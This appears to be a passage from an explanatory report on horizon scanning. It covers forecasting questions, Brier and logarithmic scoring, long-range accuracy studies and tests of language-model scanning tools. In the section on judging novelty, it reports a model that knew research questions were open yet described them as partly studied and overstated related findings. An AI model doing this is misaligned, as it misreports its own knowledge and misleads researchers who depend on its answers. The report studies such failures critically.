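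The opponents advise treating all scenarios as equally likely, but that is itself a judgement of probability. If four scenarios cannot happen together, none of them can then have more than a 25 per cent chance. The opponents are right, though, to be wary of putting one number on a detailed scenario. A scenario with five independent details, each 70 per cent likely, has only a 17 per cent chance of coming true in full. Another detail would make it less likely, even if it made the scenario more convincing.

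It therefore seems better to give probabilities to single events within a scenario. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining plausible scenarios with probability estimates. One form of this idea, which Mechanical Dolphin discusses, is to use each scenario to write a "question cluster", a group of questions with checkable answers. The university could have asked whether the government would lose its majority by a certain date, and whether overseas student numbers would fall by 10 per cent. If several answers were yes, the scenario would deserve more attention.

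*Integrated strategic forecasting* describes a similar method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The method concentrates on factors that are both important and uncertain, which is sensible because forecasting something nobody doubts is unlikely to change a decision.

### Dated questions and the Brier score

A good forecasting question needs a defined event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, refer to a "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will microplastics become a serious problem?" fails this test, while "Will the European Union ban microplastics intentionally added to products by 31 December 2025?" comes much closer to passing.

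Asking about several dates also helps. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 36 per cent over ten years and 67 per cent over 25. People tend to raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer, and writing the three estimates side by side makes this mistake easier to notice.

Once the deadline has passed, anyone can score the forecasts. The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The table shows several ways of forecasting ten issues, two of which occur.

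| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every issue | (2 × 0² + 8 × 1²) ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 on every issue | (10 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 0 on every issue | (2 × 1² + 8 × 0²) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 on every issue | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 on the two that occur, 0.1 on the rest | (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 | 0.04 |

The top row represents someone who reads a scan as a list of things that will happen. The forecast of 0.2 does much better because it matches the base rate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the issues. Only the forecasts in the bottom row distinguish between them. To demonstrate skill, a panel would therefore need to beat the base rate, since scoring below 0.25 is easy when few issues occur.

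Ten issues are too few for a firm judgement. If a third issue had occurred, the forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. A panel that repeats its scan every year could combine the scores and judge its accuracy much better after a decade.

The Brier score also adds only a small penalty for giving a rare disaster far too low a probability. If the disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.98, which is not much worse. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, with the minus sign removed, so the same two forecasters would score 2.3 and 4.6. A panel mainly worried about missing a catastrophe should probably use this score as well.

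### How accuracy falls with time

Emerging issues may take ten years or more to develop, and there is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over that long. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports very few public collections of forecasts that look more than a year ahead. When *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* appeared, Metaculus had only eight questions with scorable forecasts made five years before the answer was known. Comparing short-term questions with long-term ones can also mislead, because one group may cover rarer events than the other. A better test is to have the same people forecast the same events over different periods.

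Tetlock and colleagues had data of this kind from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries, such as Pakistan and Brazil, would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts could be checked in 2022. The table's final column gives the score for predicting the actual base rate every time, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

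| Subject | Years ahead | Events that happened | Forecasters' Brier score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years on both subjects, partly because more events had happened by then, which also made the base-rate forecast worse. The border forecasts were about a third better than the base-rate forecast at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth better at 25. The nuclear forecasts were still about 30 per cent better at 25 years, so the two-year limit that Mintzberg quoted is too pessimistic for some subjects.

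Expertise helped on only one of the subjects. In forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.05 and the others 0.08 (lower is better), but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a nuclear bomb is better understood than the politics that changes borders. If so, a panel of experts may judge a new battery well but be much worse at judging how the public will react to it.

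The study is small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to choose probabilities in steps of 0.1, which was too coarse for rare events, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Scanning panels look for new developments, so their forecasts would probably lose accuracy faster.

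### Issues that resist a dated question

Questions work best for things that people already measure. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. This was about 4 per cent above the true figure of about 6.1 billion. Few scanning hits are this easy to check. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if the information is not public or an agency no longer measures the quantity reliably.

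Slow changes in values are harder still to check, because no obvious event would settle whether Americans are growing more apathetic about the environment, as the Forest Service's scanners thought. A panel could ask what share of adults will name the environment as a major concern in a particular survey. The answer could be checked, but it would be an imperfect measure of apathy, since people may say they are concerned and do nothing, or mention the environment less because a war has broken out.

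Some issues are too new for anyone to know which forecasting questions to ask. In 2004, a marine scientist could have forecast the number of papers on microplastics, but might not have thought to ask whether researchers would find the particles in human bodies. Forecasts of wild cards are hard to check. If a panel gives an event a one-in-a-thousand chance and it does not happen, that is almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. Checking it would take thousands of similar forecasts.

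If a panel kept only the issues that make good forecasting questions, its list would shift towards subjects that are familiar, easy to measure and likely to be settled soon. The Forest Service might keep tall wooden buildings and drop public apathy, although apathy could affect its budget more. The panel's Brier score would also improve, which might encourage it to narrow the list again the following year.

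A second list, without probabilities, would suit these issues better. For each one, the panel could note what information it would need to write a question, and review the issue every year. Microplastics would probably have spent several years on that list, until there were enough measurements to write a question about them.

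## Can software and language models scan better than people?

Software can search and sort far more material than a team of people could read. It is much less clear whether software is better than people at picking out what matters. Researchers have mostly compared programs' output with past human decisions or later events, and have rarely had people and software judge the same new material.

### Five tasks and three kinds of software

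Software could take over five tasks in a scan: searching sources, removing duplicates and irrelevant items, extracting facts, grouping related items, and judging which ones matter. Keyword search finds documents that contain chosen words. Text mining uses statistics to find patterns in large collections of text. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can follow instructions written in ordinary sentences.

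| Task | Keyword search and simple rules | Text mining | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds texts containing chosen words | Finds texts similar to a known example | Suggests search terms and follows up results |
| Remove | Deletes items with the same title and address | Moves unlikely items down the list | Answers yes or no to written criteria |
| Extract | Picks out fixed patterns, such as dates | Picks out names and places | Summarises what happened, where and when |
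| Group | Sorts by tag | Clusters similar texts | Proposes a theme and names it |
| Judge | Counts mentions | Measures growth in mentions | Argues for or against an item's importance |

Text mining often turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A paper on "plastic fragments in plankton" could then have similar numbers to one on microplastics even if the two shared few words. Software can also look for signs that an idea is catching on. Wintle and colleagues mention the growing use of abbreviations, which suggests that scientists have begun to treat a technology as established.

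The UK Health Security Agency has tried using language models for several of these tasks. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* that in 2018 the agency's scanning staff spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. The agency has since used language models to read reports from GDELT, a database of news in more than 100 languages. The models discard repeated reports and record the disease or symptom, place and time each report describes. Miles and colleagues do not say how many outbreaks the models detected or missed.

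### A test on completed health scans

Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues at England's Innovation Observatory built two software tools and measured how much reading the tools could save (*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). One of them, SCANAR, sends a list of queries to Google News, collects up to 100 articles for each and removes duplicates. It puts an article near the top if Google ranked it highly and several queries found it.

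AIDOC helps an analyst filter the results. The analyst marks a few relevant items, and AIDOC moves the items with the most similar embeddings to the top. The analyst reads those, marks more, and repeats the process. In one version, a language model also judged whether each item met the scan's criteria, and a "yes" moved the item up the list. The researchers tried two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) and GPT-5 mini (August 2025 version).

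Researchers tested AIDOC on 12 completed horizon scans and four collections of papers from reviews in environmental health. People had already judged whether each item was relevant, so the researchers could count how many items a user would have read before finding 95 per cent of the relevant ones.

Their headline result is a theoretical saving of about 65 per cent, apparently the share of irrelevant items that nobody would have needed to read, leaving out one scan on which the tool failed. A stricter measure compares the reading saved with what an analyst would save by reading in random order. By that measure, the version with a language model saved an average of 50 per cent across all 16 collections, but only 39 per cent across the 12 horizon scans. These savings meant missing up to one relevant item in twenty. At that rate, the analyst on a scan of quantum technology would have missed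 about 13 of the 254 relevant news articles.

An analyst on a live scan would save less reading, because nobody knows in advance how many items are relevant. The researchers therefore added a statistical rule that estimates when it is safe to stop. It met the 95 per cent target but saved only 20 per cent of the reading. Looser settings saved up to 32 per cent but sometimes stopped too early. Even a 20 per cent saving would free one day a week for a full-time reader, if all items took equally long to read.

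AIDOC did no better than random order on a set of clinical trials involving rare diseases, because analysts had needed facts from elsewhere to decide which trials were relevant. On the quantum scan, it saved almost nothing without a language model and 29 per cent with one. Articles about vague and distant uses had caused most of the errors, and the saving rose to 50 per cent when the researchers stopped counting them as relevant.

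That is a serious weakness for a scanning tool, because many weak signals are vague and distant. Ranking items by their similarity to earlier finds also pushes unfamiliar kinds of issue down the list. An analyst could reduce this risk by reading a random sample from the bottom of the list. The test also could not show whether software finds items that people overlook, because it treated one analyst's decisions on each scan as the correct answers.

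### BackTrend: rebuilding past weak signals

An analyst can judge an article's relevance on the day it appears, but its importance may take years to become clear. *BackTrend*, a test published by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues in September 2026, avoided the wait by starting with research topics that had already matured and working backwards.

1. They took 25 topics in artificial intelligence, such as "large language models", from a 2024 European Commission report.
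2. They collected about 278,000 papers on these topics from 2019 to 2024.
3. A language model extracted research problems and methods from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, and software merged similar ones.
4. The researchers kept candidates that had started out rare, grown, and then reached at least 1.2 times their earlier peak in 2024, as a share of the topic's papers.
5. Two of the researchers checked the 125 remaining candidates. The final list had 66 weak signals, spread over 18 of the topics.

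One candidate that went through all these stages was language models that look up documents before answering. Ideas often change their names as they mature, so for 2024 the researchers counted papers that cited a candidate's early papers, rather than papers that used its wording. This catches renamed ideas, but a paper may cite earlier work only in passing, so some of the apparent growth in 2024 may come from the change of measure.

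Each system received the name of a mature topic and had to list at least ten early signals from 2019 to 2023, ranked from most to least confident, with separate lists for problems and methods. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, identified which predictions matched the reference list, and two people checked the matches independently.

In the table, F1 combines the share of a system's predictions that were correct with the share of reference signals it found. The last column gives the share of reference signals found in the system's first ten predictions.

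| System | How it worked | F1 | Found in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Language model alone | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model alone | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Language model alone | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Given 50 papers to read | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Given 50 papers to read | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | Searched in several rounds | 5.6% | 10.4% |
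| DR-Tulu-8B | Searched in several rounds | 6.0% | 14.4% |

Even the best system missed more than four-fifths of the signals. But the F1 scores understate how well the systems did, because the systems had to give at least ten predictions and more than half of the reference lists contained only one signal. A system that gave exactly ten predictions and found every signal once would have had an average F1 score of only about 34 per cent.

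Many wrong predictions were close to a real signal but too broad, too narrow or about a related question. Two people reviewed 100 unmatched predictions; one judged 57 per cent plausible and the other 49 per cent, so the reference list may have left out some real signals. However, plausibility is an easier standard to meet, since a plausible signal need not have led to anything.

More searching helped only up to a point. Tongyi found 6.6 per cent of the signals without searching, 18.2 per cent with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10.4 per cent with no limit on rounds.

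BackTrend did not test human scanners, who might have scored poorly too under such strict matching. It also gave each system the topic that would become important, which a real scanner does not know.

### When a model already knows the outcome

In a backtest, which is a test on past events, a language model may recall an outcome instead of predicting it. For example, the training data of a model trained in 2025 may include what happened in 2024. Researchers call this problem leakage. BackTrend instructed the models to use only evidence from before 2024, and blocked later papers from the systems that could search. But Zhou and colleagues accept that an instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training, and they treat the scores of the three models that worked alone as optimistic. Leakage would raise scores, so it cannot explain why these were low, but it would have made a high score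 very hard to interpret.

Other backtests have had the same problem. *OracleProto* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore known outcomes does not reliably stop them from influencing its forecasts. It adds that a published training cutoff date does not guarantee that a model has no later information. In *TEMPO* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B had a leakage rate of 12.7 per cent when ranking shares, despite an instruction about dates, and its answers sometimes cited later closing prices. A special training method reduced leakage to between 0.6 and 3.7 per cent across the models and tasks tested.

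Search engines' date filters also leak information from after the cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found such information on about a third of the pages that Google and DuckDuckGo returned with a date limit. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) offers a way to measure how much leaked facts influenced each prediction, which is more useful than counting them.

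It is safer to choose models whose training ended before the events being forecast. In *ForeSci* (June 2026), Tian, Yin and colleagues set 500 tasks about where AI research would go next, and used only model versions with stated training cutoffs before 30 September 2025. They also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for names that appeared only later, and found no leaks among 117 suspicious mentions.

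GPT-5.2 alone scored 0.62 out of 1 for agreement with later developments. Three research agents using the same model, which gathered and analyzed papers before answering, scored between 0.64 and 0.65. The agents improved more on a measure of how persuasive reviewers would find the answers, scoring about 0.74 or 0.75 compared with 0.69 for the model alone. One agent running on Qwen3-235B scored 0.89 for how well evidence supported its answer but only 0.20 for agreement with later developments. Good sourcing is therefore not a reliable sign that a report's prediction is likely to be right.

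Vague predictions also make language models' forecasts hard to judge, as they do with human panels. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (September 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues had models read recent machine-learning papers and propose five ideas, then looked for matches in papers from the following months. Working from a summary of recent papers, Qwen2.5-14B had at least one match in 95 per cent of 624 trials, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-4.1. But Qwen's ideas were broader. Among ideas from several systems, about 21 per cent of the most specific matched a later paper, compared with 41 per cent of the vaguest. Li and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the later papers in training.

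### Can a model tell whether an issue is new?

Scanners also need to know whether an issue is already familiar. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested this in November with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Its answers tended to make open questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had shown.

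A scanner who asks a chatbot for background on a new issue could therefore drop it as old news. The model contained much better information than its answers conveyed, which is encouraging because the answers are easier to fix. Zyskind built corrected answers from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, and the share that plainly said a question was open rose to 95 per cent.

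BackTrend did not include GPT-6-Astra, so BackTrend's low scores do not show the limit of what newer models can do. However, Zyskind's questions were about the existing literature, and a model could answer all of them correctly without knowing which new ideas will matter.

### Chatbots and infectious disease

Miles and colleagues also tried Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in a Brazilian project on infectious disease. In 2024 they asked it what kinds of weak signal might warn of an outbreak. It listed eight, including school absences, drug sales and unusual animal deaths. The list was reasonable, but when they asked about signs that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, Copilot gave almost the same answer.

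The project team also asked Copilot to simulate a panel of experts voting on the cause of a future pandemic. In a comparison dated June 2023, the real Brazilian panel overwhelmingly chose a virus, while Copilot's simulated panel gave many more votes to bacteria. Miles and colleagues call such answers "fabricated data" and suggest using them to start a discussion. That limit seems sensible, because the simulated votes reflect what people have already written, and adding them to the real votes would count old opinions again.

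They also warn of invented facts, biased sources and staff who rely too heavily on the software. These concerns are reasonable, but a few conversations with one chatbot cannot show how often such failures occur. In *Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning*, O'Keefe and Marshall (2025) compared 25 models in December 2025 and rated five as excellent at handling noisy data. They used chatbots to help compare the models' features and did not measure accuracy on real scans.

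### Knowledge that experts do not write down

Experts may notice things that never reach a document. Yuan argues in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (May 2026) that much expert judgement is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words. A design director may feel that a project is "losing coherence" long before it misses a deadline. A single hesitation or change of tone could mean many things, and becomes informative only when it recurs or grows. Yuan concludes that before a system could model how experts sense change, it would have to record such signs over a long period and have experts correct its interpretations.

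The argument is plausible, and Yuan identifies a real gap in software that reads only published text. But Yuan does not test the proposal, and most of the examples concern teams and projects rather than the world outside an organisation. Some hunches will also be prejudice or habit, and a system that learned to copy an expert would copy those too. Yuan recognises that a record of people's tone and hesitation could also be used to monitor staff.

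An organisation could test the idea more simply by having scanners record each hunch with a date and a probability, then checking whether the hunches came true more often than predictions based on documents alone. If they did not, there would be little reason to build a system to model scanners' hunches.

### What wider coverage costs

Automated searching lets a small team cover more sources and repeat the search regularly. The Innovation Observatory used a tool called SCANAR to scan news about health screening every week, and this scan entered its second year in 2026. SCANAR keeps every article it retrieves, so analysts can check later for anything they missed.

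Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. Suppose one item in 1,000 matters, and software catches 95 per cent of the important items but wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest. Given 100,000 items, it would pass 95 important ones and 4,995 others. In the Australian biosecurity system that found the oyster virus, experts sort the items, and the software can learn from the ones they reject.

Invented items are easier to control. A team can refuse any item without a working link and an exact passage from the source. Schmidt and colleagues used a template to ask the language model to quote the passage behind each decision. A simple program could then check that the passage appears in the source, though a person would still have to check that it supports the claim.

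Software also misses anything offline, private or behind a paywall. The earliest reports of COVID-19 came from individual doctors in Wuhan, and a person with the right contacts may hear such news before it is online. A keyword search for "microplastic" would also miss a paper that used only the term "plastic fragments". Embeddings and language models can find related work that uses different terms, but somebody still has to specify the subject.

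Teams should also record how they used the software, so that others can repeat a scan or find out why it missed something. In July 2026, O'Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall found no guidance written specifically for reporting this and proposed 46 items to include (*Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*). The list reflects their judgement and still needs validation.

The annual conservation scan could provide a fair comparison between people and software. Before the next panel meets, its organisers could have a language model score the panel's long list of issues in the same way, and keep the results sealed until the panel has voted. Ten years later, outside graders could compare both rankings with what happened. The 2026 list would be less suitable because its 15 chosen issues are already published, and a model might look them up.
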